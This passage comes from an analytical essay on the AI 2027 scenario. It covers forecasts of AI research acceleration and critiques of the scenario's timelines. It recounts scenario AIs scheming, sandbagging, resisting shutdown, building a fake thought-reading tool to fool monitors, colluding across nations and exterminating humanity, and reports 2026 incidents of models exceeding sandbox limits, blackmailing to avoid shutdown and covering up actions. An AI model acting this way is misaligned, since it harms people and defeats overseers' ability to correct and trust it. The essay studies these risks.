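| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 | 250 |
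| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | – | 2,000 |

To estimate each gap, they first asked how long human researchers would take to reach the next milestone without help from AI or any increase in training compute. They then shortened that time according to how much AI would speed up the work.

AI 2027 gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, or very close to one. It gives a 55% chance that the coder would need new kinds of training tasks, which people could build in a few years, and a 30% chance of a scientific obstacle, such as a need to learn from much less data. If the coder isn't already a superhuman researcher, the median estimate for closing the gap is four years.

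They derived the 19 years by assuming diminishing returns, with each doubling of total research improving the AIs by the same factor. They supposed that 10 years of research would lead to an AI as good as OpenBrain's median researcher, and 5 more to one as good as its best. Total research would then have grown by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years to 15. By definition, a superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median, so total research has to grow by a factor of 1.5 two more times, from 15 years to 33.75, which takes about 19 years. If the step from median to best took 10 years instead of 5, the same calculation would give 60 years.

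The shortening works as follows. Suppose a gap would take humans *H* years, and the multiplier rises exponentially from *a* to *b* as the AIs cross it. The time needed is then

*H* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*).

The 19-year gap, with a multiplier that rises from 25 to 250, takes 0.3 years, or less than four months. The 95-year gap takes about two months. In total, 118 years of human research fit into the nine months between March and December 2027.

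The median forecast for superintelligence is four months later than in the story, but the ranges matter more. The 80% range for how long human researchers would need to close the last gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The scenario's stated margin is a pace up to five times faster or slower, so the developments of 2027 could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

The multipliers are as uncertain as the gaps. To get 25 for the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland began with a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work 60% as fast with a tenth of the compute. They lowered this to 40% for frontier companies, where research depends more on compute. From this they calculated that staff working 30 times faster with no extra chips would make progress about 7 times as fast. They then added factors for more workers, better workers and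 a loss of diversity, which brought the total to 26. One person in the poll had answered 20%, and using that figure instead of 40% would give a result of about 10.

A second method, based on a survey of five people from frontier companies, gave 24. But when the authors extended the approach they had used for the superhuman coder, listing each way the AIs would help, they got 417. They set this figure aside because it felt too high. They were probably right to, but it means they chose the method largely on their intuition about the answer.

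### Would research really accelerate this much?

One common objection is based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, such as collecting data from people, research as a whole can't become more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this assumes the AIs would do the same research as people do, only faster. An AI that chose experiments three times as valuable would triple progress even if each experiment took as long as before. The reply works if AIs can become far better than people at choosing experiments. The authors think there is room for at least a 1,000-fold improvement, because the best human researchers are so far ahead of average ones and show no sign of being near a limit.

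A deeper disagreement is about how quickly improvements become harder to find. Researchers describe this with a number called *r*, which is how many times the AIs' value as researchers doubles when the total amount of research doubles. If *r* is above 1, the AIs improve faster than further improvements get harder to find, so progress accelerates even with a fixed supply of chips, whereas progress slows if *r* is below 1.

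Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for *r* is about 4. Tom Davidson, whose economic model of AI takeoff influenced theirs, estimated it at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Erdil and Barnett of Epoch AI think *r* is probably near or below 1 once the need for experiments and data is included, and that AI research on a fixed supply of chips would make the software less than ten times as efficient before progress slowed.

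Davidson mainly measures how much cheaper it becomes to train a model to a given level of ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that this misses abilities which older methods could never have produced, however much was spent. They write that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without becoming as good as the best chess programs. This is a reasonable argument for a higher *r*, but it doesn't establish how much higher, and they acknowledge that such gains are hard to measure. Their own figure of 4 rests on a guess that it would take 5 years to get from a median AI researcher to the best. If it would take 10 years, *r* falls to 2.3. Progress would still accelerate at that value, whereas Erdil and Barnett's estimate would rule out most of what happens in the story after June 2027.

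The story also depends on AI having sped up research considerably before 2027. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that when the authors checked their forecast against events, they estimated that the speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted by then.

### Would AI automate coding by March 2027?

All these estimates start from a superhuman coder in March 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast that date partly from work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. In early 2025 the best model could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and about every four months since 2024.

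Lifland and Jurkovic used a doubling time of 4.5 months. At a steady pace, a 15-minute horizon would grow to about 10 hours by March 2027. They gave a 40% to 45% chance that progress would be "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, but even then the horizon would reach only about 38 hours, roughly a working week. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about a month and a half, and Lifland thought ten years. With these middle values, the model reaches a superhuman coder in 2027 only if AI is also speeding up AI research. However, the simulations used wide ranges of values, and many runs reached a superhuman coder sooner.

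In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of this model. One complaint was that the superexponential curve reaches infinity after a fixed time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 45 months, whether the horizon starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. Titotal also showed that the model fitted past data poorly, and that very different curves fit the data about equally well.

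In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), Lifland and his colleagues agreed that many curves were possible and traced most of the poor fit to the programming error described earlier. They paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, who had found problems in the model. With Lifland's estimates, fixing those problems moved the model's median arrival date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

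They still defend the superexponential curve, and Lifland now thinks it deserved more weight than he gave it. An AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the curve must at some point rise faster than an exponential. He also argues that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do, since they all depend on planning and noticing mistakes. Once an AI has those skills, going from a one-year task to a two-year task may take little extra progress. He replies to the 15-nanosecond objection that a model with such a short horizon would also have a longer doubling time, so its horizon would not become infinite on the same date.

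These are good reasons to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but the forecast for 2027 depends on when it bends. Lifland guesses that the effect becomes substantial once AIs can do tasks that take people weeks or months. He concedes that the formula speeds up progress too much before then.

FutureSearch, a group of professional forecasters who contributed to the project, gave a median forecast of 2033 for a superhuman coder, later than either Lifland or Jurkovic. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, they argue that an AI could do very well on realistic eight-hour coding tasks in a controlled setting and still be far from replacing a company's engineers. They estimated that AI would need about 18 months of progress at the 2024 rate to learn to work from a vague description without ready-made tests, compared with Lifland's estimate of 6 months and Jurkovic's of 3. *Comments on AI 2027*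 objects more generally to forecasts that list the gaps between a test and a real job, because people are bad at judging what a job requires and discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. For example, people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well.

The best-known evidence for the story's dates was a graph of time horizons, in which a steep curve passed through METR's results and reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. The timelines model had not produced that curve, so people who compared new AI systems with it were not checking them against the actual forecast. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project acknowledged a mistake in generating the curve and added an actual trajectory from the model, along with curves for Kokotajlo's and Lifland's later median dates.

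## Why does the company's most capable AI turn against it, and what leads to the vote?

In AI 2027, OpenBrain unintentionally makes Agent-4 hostile through training, by rewarding its models for succeeding at tasks and appearing honest. When the company can't check an answer, a model that misleads convincingly scores as well as one that tells the truth, and sometimes better.

Agent-3 already has this problem. On well-defined machine learning tasks, researchers can tell true reports from false ones and reward the true ones, and the model passes their honesty tests. On politics or philosophy, it tells people what they want to hear. Before its honesty training, it sometimes makes up data. The researchers catch fewer such cases as training goes on, but they don't know whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. People need several days to check what it does in one. In the supplement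 *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) assumes that about 95% of research effort and experimental compute goes into making the models better at their tasks, which leaves little for alignment.

### How training bends the persona

A model that has only learned to predict text can imitate almost any author, and the AI Futures Project treats it as harmless. If its prompt introduces a conversation with a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, it writes what such an assistant would write. OpenBrain then successfully trains it to play that character all the time.

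The trouble starts when OpenBrain trains the model on long, difficult tasks, which distorts its character in several ways. The model can come to define "honest" so loosely that a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie. It can also start to put helpfulness above honesty and accept a lie when it needs one to be helpful. And it might at first gather information and resources because they help it assist people. Reasoning back to that purpose every time uses computation and occasionally gets in the way, so training gradually removes the step, and the model then gathers them for their own sake.

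In AI 2027, Agent-2 is mostly aligned, though it flatters people and repeats the company line. Agent-3 is misaligned but not adversarially so. It does what looks good to OpenBrain instead of what is good, but it concentrates on its tasks and doesn't think much about its long-term goals. It makes some attempt to align Agent-4 to the Spec, but fails for much the same reasons as the humans did.

Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3 and receives far more training, much of it in simulated companies staffed by copies of itself. Agent-3 helps to grade it but can't follow its neuralese, and when copies of Agent-4 grade one another, their goals keep drifting. Agent-4 ends up adversarially misaligned, meaning that it knows it wants something different from what OpenBrain wants and schemes to get it. It wants to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. It cares about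 people roughly as much as most people care about insects. AI 2027 invites sceptics to read words such as "wants" as "behaves as if it wants". Individual copies don't mind being shut down, which happens constantly in ordinary research, but the collective tries to preserve itself, as human organisations do, because surviving helps with everything else it wants.

### How likely are these goals?

The authors considered misalignment the most likely outcome, as Lifland told Filan, but they were much less sure of the particular goals. Kokotajlo's supplement gives three of the authors' estimates of which goals would feature prominently in an AI at the level of Agent-3:

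| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the written Spec | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Doing what the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Getting rewarded | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies for reward, including generally useful things such as power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else, such as a role from science fiction | 50% | 90% | 50% |

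Each column adds up to more than 100% because an AI can have several goals at once.

The case for "getting rewarded" as an AI's goal is that any other goal will sometimes lead an AI to score lower, and training will then push it closer to caring about its score. An AI that understands its situation scores best by trying to score. People are the main counterexample, because dopamine reinforces their behaviour throughout life, yet few apart from drug addicts and committed egoists organise their lives around it.

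The argument that AIs learn proxies for their intended goals rests partly on an experiment with a small network that learned to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the network went past it towards the top right corner. Seeking the cheese and seeking the corner had earned the same score in training, so the score could not determine which goal the network learned. In the story, Agent-4 learns to value knowledge and influence in the same way that the network learned to head for the corner. But as Kokotajlo notes, following the Spec would also earn high scores in training, so an AI might just as well learn to do that.

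Kokotajlo and Larsen wrote the same story, but Kokotajlo thinks it ten times as likely as Larsen does that reward itself will be a prominent goal. Their disagreement reflects how little anyone knows about which goals networks learn easily. The table doesn't give the probability that an AI will plot against its developer. An AI with a loose idea of honesty could do a lot of harm without plotting. To become like Agent-4, it would also have to notice the conflict with its developer and have a goal that extends beyond its current task.

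All three authors also see at least an 80% chance that an AI would pursue different goals in different circumstances. For example, it might think of itself as following the Spec but persuade itself that this usually means doing whatever earns reward. It would then obey the Spec only where the Spec clearly and explicitly forbade something.

### What happened in 2026

A model behaved rather like this in one of the four incidents examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). In each, a Claude model attempting a hacking exercise was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet, and it broke into other organisations' systems. Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The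 model then used a password or key that one of those systems had leaked to enter a security company's database.

Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. The investigators showed fresh copies of the model the evidence it had seen, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the original had clearly said so only about 1% of the time. The investigators also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the target was real. In about 88% of these replays, up from 11%, the model wrote that the target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that it was dealing with the public internet.

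*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic's first account in July, treated the cases as closer to operational failures. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were misaligned because they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the exercise. Mythos 5 therefore looks like Agent-3, which bends its principles to finish the job, rather than Agent-4.

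The finding about concealment covers only those four cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, in which British government testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took a series of unauthorised actions. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, lists "attempts to cover up disallowed actions" among the things Claude and other AI systems have done. Covering up a forbidden action is a step towards Agent-4's behaviour, but a model might do it only to finish a task, with no long-term plan.

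The evidence about causes is mixed. If AI 2027 is right, biased reasoning should get worse as a model trains on more tasks. Anthropic found that it did not increase during reinforcement learning, and that it was lowest in two of the newest models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic also deliberately trained a version of an older model, Opus 4.8, on tasks that rewarded cheating. In a simulation based on a real attack by OpenAI's models, that version attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Claude models never did. Bad rewards can therefore produce something like the behaviour AI 2027 describes, but developers can reduce it by finding and removing the tasks that reward cheating. In the scenario, OpenBrain does too little of this, partly because its graders can't recognise the problem.

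*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for optimism. Earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid shutdown, or sabotaged a rival's work. Training a model on thousands of examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate of such behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the AI resisted, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient method was to train the model on conversations in which it advised a person facing an ethical dilemma. These conversations were very different from the test, but they worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times larger.

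They also found that training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AIs improved behaviour, and that the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training can adopt different values, depending on which Spec their earlier training documents described. A company may therefore have more influence over what a model learns from its Spec than OpenBrain has in the scenario.

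These results don't test the story's central mechanism, though. To check whether the improvement lasted, Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, whereas Agent-3 goes wrong during long training to succeed at difficult work. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its tasks rewarded cheating. They also think the blackmail came mostly from gaps in safety training, so the models fell back on what they had read about AIs, including science fiction. If so, a text predictor isn't quite as harmless a starting point as AI 2027 assumes.

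### Would a scheming AI look any different?

Agent-4 would look well behaved. It does most of what OpenBrain asks, partly from habit and partly because people would notice if it stopped being useful and would retrain it. Current models also seem mostly well behaved. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work for signs of internet access and found no other incident as serious as the four, and Claude Opus 4.5 never chose blackmail or sabotage in the tests Kutasov and colleagues used. These results don't rule out a model like Agent-4, because it could produce similar ones.

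Agent-4 also does not try to escape, because OpenBrain will let it design the next model, Agent-5, as long as the company trusts it. OpenBrain wants Agent-5 to follow the Spec, but Agent-4 intends to give it the goal of serving Agent-4. An escape would put that opportunity at risk, since someone would probably notice eventually. The AI Futures Project concedes that a real AI might judge this differently. It might find it hard to control its successor's goals, or expect a company in a race to do little about a failed escape. Escaping would also let it act without waiting for human approval.

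Good test results can mislead in practice as well. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored a perfect 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment, but had recognised that it was being tested. A perfect score may therefore reveal little about how a model behaves elsewhere, although a model that recognises a test may behave just as well outside it.

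If a scheming AI and an honest one would behave identically, good behaviour can't show that a model is safe, but it can't support the claim that the model is scheming either. Researchers would need other evidence, such as the model's reasoning or its internal activity. In 2026 they can still read much of models' reasoning, an ability OpenBrain loses in the scenario when its models switch to neuralese. Lindsey thinks this ability may be shrinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

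In the story, attempts to understand Agent-4 circuit by circuit fail, while cruder detectors partly work. Real research groups have moved in a similar direction. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

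### What gives Agent-4 away

In September 2027, Agent-3 raises the alarm after finding that copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks when random noise disturbs their workings. Noise ought to make a model worse, so this suggests that Agent-4 has been holding back. Separately, detectors trained on examples of bad behaviour show that Agent-4 is often thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work.

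Each sign could have a harmless explanation. Small changes often affect models in strange ways, and the detectors are known for false alarms. But two weak signs can be persuasive together. Suppose the researchers started with a 20% suspicion that Agent-4 was scheming, and that each sign is three times as likely if it is scheming as if it isn't. One sign would raise their suspicion to 43%, and both would raise it to 69% if the signs are independent. If the same harmless quirk caused both, the second would add almost nothing.

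The researchers' third piece of evidence comes from models they deliberately made deceptive in order to study them. OpenBrain's methods can't reliably detect the deception in these models, let alone remove it. This shows that Agent-4 could have passed its safety tests even if it were scheming, though it doesn't show that Agent-4 is scheming. The researchers set out their case in an internal memo.

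The AI Futures Project thinks it very plausible that a real company would never notice the scheming. Agent-4 is already better than people at AI research, and the authors don't know how much effort the leading company would put into looking for it. The scenario is more optimistic than the authors were, because people get a warning before the decision.

### Why stopping is costly

The safety team wants to pause Agent-4 and have Agent-3 help design a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but they worry about China.

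That worry goes back to February 2027, when Chinese agents steal Agent-2's weights. An AI monitoring OpenBrain's network traffic notices the theft too late to prevent it. The President had just decided against nationalising the company, after advisers from the tech industry warned that this would destroy what made it valuable. He now puts military and intelligence staff on its security team and authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, because China has cut its main AI site off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

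By August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. It has about 10% of the world's AI compute to OpenBrain's 20%, and it loses its last spy in OpenBrain that month. DeepCent works at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute, so if OpenBrain paused, DeepCent might need about four months to catch up. But DeepCent would speed up as its own models improved, and OpenBrain's leaders can't know how long a pause would have to last.

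### The leak, the committee and the vote

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*, which runs it under the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". A public backlash follows, and Congress issues subpoenas. The White House, already nervous about how fast AI was improving, now worries about misalignment, job losses, and a private company with so much power and aims of its own.

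The government responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, on which several officials join the company's leaders in managing the project. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but backs down after employees protest. The committee's first big decision is whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4 internally.

The worried researchers want all such use to stop. They say that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on an AI that may be misaligned, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would mean giving up America's lead unless the government sabotaged China's project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. They consider both options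 extreme and unlikely.

America caused some of that difficulty itself. China had made overtures about an arms control treaty in August, but American officials preferred to try to extend their lead instead. OpenBrain's leaders also fear that a pause could give China control over the future, which assumes that China could control the AI it built. DeepCent built its programme on the stolen Agent-2 and is in just as much of a hurry, so it could well end up with a misaligned AI too. In that case, a Chinese victory would also lead to the outcome the safety team fears.

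Although the evidence is inconclusive, even a modest chance of a takeover can justify a long delay if the harm would be large enough. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much risk the company should accept to stay ahead than about what the warning signs mean.

The chief executive, pretending to be neutral, proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while research continues at almost full speed. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues give a reason to distrust these safeguards. When they trained a model on scenarios close to their test, it behaved better on the test but not on separate audits. They warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. If Agent-4's warning signs disappeared after training, the committee could easily mistake that for proof that the model was now aligned.

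In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. If two members of the majority had changed their minds, the vote would have gone the other way, as it does in the slowdown ending.

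## What happens if the company races on?

After the 6–4 vote, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. The company announces extra safety measures, but these are only a change to the Spec and some retraining with a new technique. The warning signs disappear because Agent-4 has become more careful about hiding the goals it acquired in training. OpenBrain's leaders take their disappearance as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

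OpenBrain next wants a successor, so Agent-4 faces the alignment problem that its makers failed to solve, but with far more resources. AI 2027 gives OpenBrain about ten human alignment researchers, helped by copies of Agent-3 whose judgment they can't trust, while Agent-4 has 300,000 copies of itself thinking at 60 times human speed. Agent-4 can do most of the work openly, because research on aligning Agent-5 to Agent-4 looks much like research on aligning Agent-5 to the Spec. When people ask about the suspicious parts, Agent-4 pretends they are too complicated for humans to understand.

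Agent-4 also has to decide which goals to pass on. Its own are a mix of drives from training, and it can't tell which it would keep after more thought. It postpones the question by giving Agent-5 a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 will gather power and remove threats, and Agent-4 can decide later how to use that power.

In November 2027, Agent-4 comes to understand its own network well enough to rewrite much of it as readable but very long computer code. The result is Agent-5, the story's first superintelligent AI researcher. OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of it, which share one memory.

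### How Agent-5 gains power

Agent-5 gains power mostly by being useful. OpenBrain still has older models monitor it, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 can't keep up with it, and Agent-4 is on its side. Agent-5 also designed much of the monitoring system. Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The tool gives correct results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

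The Oversight Committee sees plenty of evidence that it can trust Agent-5 and none that would persuade the committee to stop. Agent-5 offers to run power plants and data centres better, develop profitable products, lobby the government and carry out cyberattacks that China couldn't trace. DeepCent is now three months behind. China's General Secretary, who has also heard the case that the AIs are misaligned, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why America should stop when it is winning, and he lets the race continue.

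By December, senior members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 over video, and most do so for hours a day. Those who refuse lose ground to rivals who use it. Agent-5 adjusts its advice slightly to suit its own ends and trades favours between politicians. It would blackmail an official only if it were extremely sure nobody would find out.

The authors think Agent-5 could plausibly seize power by force at this point. It holds back because people might still manage to switch it off, and because an AI that wants the resources of space loses only a tiny fraction of them by starting a few years late. AI 2027 says December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control. Nobody in the story notices when that month passes. The economy is booming, and earlier predictions of AI disasters haven't come true, so the few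 people who warn about Agent-5 sound like conspiracy theorists.

On whether an AI could manipulate officials this well, the AI Futures Project's reply to early critics recounts an exchange on the podcast Risky Business. The forecaster Nate Silver argued that good poker players don't let opponents manipulate them. His co-host, Maria Konnikova, answered that poker players know everyone at the table is against them, whereas people in ordinary life have to stay open to real allies. The officials in the story are like people in ordinary life, since Agent-5's advice does help them. The AI Futures Project adds that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems right about how Agent-5 first wins trust, but keeping that trust for two and a half years, without one revealing mistake among hundreds of thousands of copies, is harder.

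### The robot economy

AI 2027 assumes that copies of Agent-5 read, write and think about 200 times as fast as a person, so by mid-2028 a century of thinking time has passed inside the Agent-5 collective in half a year. But a six-week laboratory experiment still takes six weeks, which at that speed is like waiting 23 years. Agent-5 therefore has a strong reason to want more laboratories, factories and machines.

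Agent-5 fuels an arms race by convincing American commanders that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same case about America in Beijing. Both countries create special economic zones, where the government waives the usual rules and an AI plans production. At first people do much of the physical work, following detailed instructions from Agent-5 through phones and augmented-reality glasses. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on how AI could transform manufacturing, estimates that human labour directed by AI in this way could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. The zones produce some weapons and consumer goods, but mostly more factories. By the end of 2028 the zones are making a million robots a month.

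AI 2027 uses car factories to estimate how fast a fully robotic economy could grow. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 750,000 cars a year, which weigh about 1.5 million tons, while the plant probably weighs well under a million tons. If a factory can produce more than its own weight in machinery in a year, perhaps a robotic economy could copy itself in about that time. Trade with the human economy would speed up growth further, because the robots could buy parts and strip old equipment. The world economy now takes about 20 years to double. In the story, growth becomes about 32 times faster, which implies a doubling time of seven or eight months.

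Weight is a crude guide because a car factory buys steel, chips and most of its parts from other companies. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, accounted for these purchases by using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculated how fast the whole system could expand if robots did all the work and output went back into building more capacity. It doubled about once a year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction delays. If half the output went to consumers instead, it doubled every 20 months. Binder assumed 2017 production methods and no superintelligence, so his result is good independent support for the story's growth rate.

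Binder's work gives less support to the story's dates. The one-year doubling applies to an economy that already has its robots. Starting from today's economy, he expects total production to take several years to double, and electricity generation about four. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimated that the world was making perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year in early 2025. The story's million a month is 1,200 times as many. In a comment on the forum version, Kokotajlo guessed from aircraft production in the Second World War that an all-out effort without AI might increase robot output tenfold each year. At that rate, a 1,200-fold increase would take just over three years. The story has a higher starting point by 2028 and superintelligent planners, but it allows only about one year for the increase.

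The difficulty is setting up new production quickly. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, gives the example of Willow Run, a wartime factory that was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government asked Ford to build it. AI 2027 assumes that a superintelligence could do in one year what officials in the 1940s did in three. Even Alexander says he is sceptical of this part. The quantity of material isn't an obstacle, and money is unlikely to be one. If each robot weighs about 70 kilograms, 12 million of them weigh little more than half as much as the cars the Shanghai plant makes in a year. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks.

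A slower build-up would mostly delay the ending, because Agent-5 already has political control and can wait. Whether machines can do without people altogether matters more, because an AI that killed everyone too early would have nobody to repair its power stations or make its chips. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. Lee argues that robots lack the human hand's sense of touch and wear out much sooner than a human body. Much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory is also in its workers' heads, and he thinks that if they all vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories from textbooks.

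Cotra replies that robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. She says companies will train AIs on the work of chip factories because it is so profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error. This is reasonable if the AI has time to make mistakes. Even Cotra's forecast points to the mid-2030s, but unlike the story, it doesn't start from superintelligence at the end of 2027.

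### The deal, and the end of humanity

Only DeepCent-2, the leading Chinese AI, understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's position. It is also misaligned, with somewhat different goals, and the two AIs agree to support each other against the humans. In 2029, with both countries heavily armed, the AIs propose a peace agreement. America and China will each replace their AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which will supposedly want both nations and everyone else to flourish. The two misaligned AIs would rather share the world than fight over it, so Consensus-1 actually carries out a compromise between them.

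The replacement happens gradually and under inspection, so that neither side has to trust the other. If America tried to cheat after moving 30% of its AI infrastructure over to Consensus-1, it would have to fight that 30%, which would now enforce the treaty, as well as all of China's infrastructure. The further the replacement goes, the less cheating can achieve. But the method requires an AI that will reliably keep to a treaty, which the AIs in the story have learned how to build and the humans haven't.

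Consensus-1 delays its betrayal because each month it grows stronger and people trust it more. By early 2030 the robots have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and Consensus-1 easily gets permission to build where people live. In mid-2030 it decides that people are in the way. It kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies. Laboratories and data centres eventually cover the Earth. Bioengineered, human-like creatures sit in offices and approve of whatever the AIs do. Agent-4's training had rewarded it for impressing people, and the creatures' approval satisfies what remains of that drive.

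### Would defences improve as well?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay much the same. He finds this hard to reconcile with a world where most diseases have been cured. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the plains with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit sensors and air filters in buildings.

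Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. These measures would lower that to about 0.8, and an outbreak dies out when each case causes fewer than one new case. Constant monitoring for unknown viruses would also make a silent attack much harder. Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an AI that was already powerful and had a lot to lose, though he doesn't claim that people would come through such an attack unharmed.

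He is similarly hopeful about hacking. A superhuman bug-finder is dangerous if only attackers have it, but if everyone does, programmers can find bugs before they release their software. He proposes that people resist persuasion by using their own loyal AIs to check what other AIs tell them. He says all of this works only if Consensus-1 does not control everyone's physical security, cannot disable all defences at once by hacking, and does not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody tries to defend themselves.

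Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that these conditions don't hold in the race ending. The advanced technologies of 2028 and 2029 all come from OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs or their descendants, and nobody has a trustworthy AI that is nearly as capable. Consensus-1 could fund many visible defence projects and leave out the ones that would stop it. In the same discussion, the takeoff researcher Tom Davidson suggested that OpenBrain's staff could ask their AI for the 50 best defensive ideas and have human experts draw up a separate list. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo eventually agreed that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and pushed for defences, but in the story OpenBrain's leaders trust Agent-5.

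Buterin's argument is strong against the quick, clean victory in AI 2027. Kokotajlo concedes that a real one would probably be messier, perhaps more like a war, and says the authors were under pressure to keep the story short. The argument is much weaker if people have already handed their armies and factories to a misaligned AI. Its strength depends on earlier events, above all whether a trustworthy AI is close behind the leader.

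Kokotajlo fears that a trustworthy AI six months behind would lose, while Davidson thinks six months matters little when it takes years to build physical infrastructure. If production doubles every year, a six-month lead gives the leader only about 1.4 times as much output, which supports Davidson's view. But six months could also separate a slightly superhuman AI from a vastly superhuman one, and the more capable AI might find a way to sabotage its rival's defences. Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another and at least one had an aligned AI. The authors now expect a close race, so the first part of that condition looks more likely than it did when they wrote the story. But Kokotajlo doubts that a company with an aligned AI would stay that close, because he expects that aligning an AI properly would set the company back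 by more than three months.

### Would the AIs side with each other?

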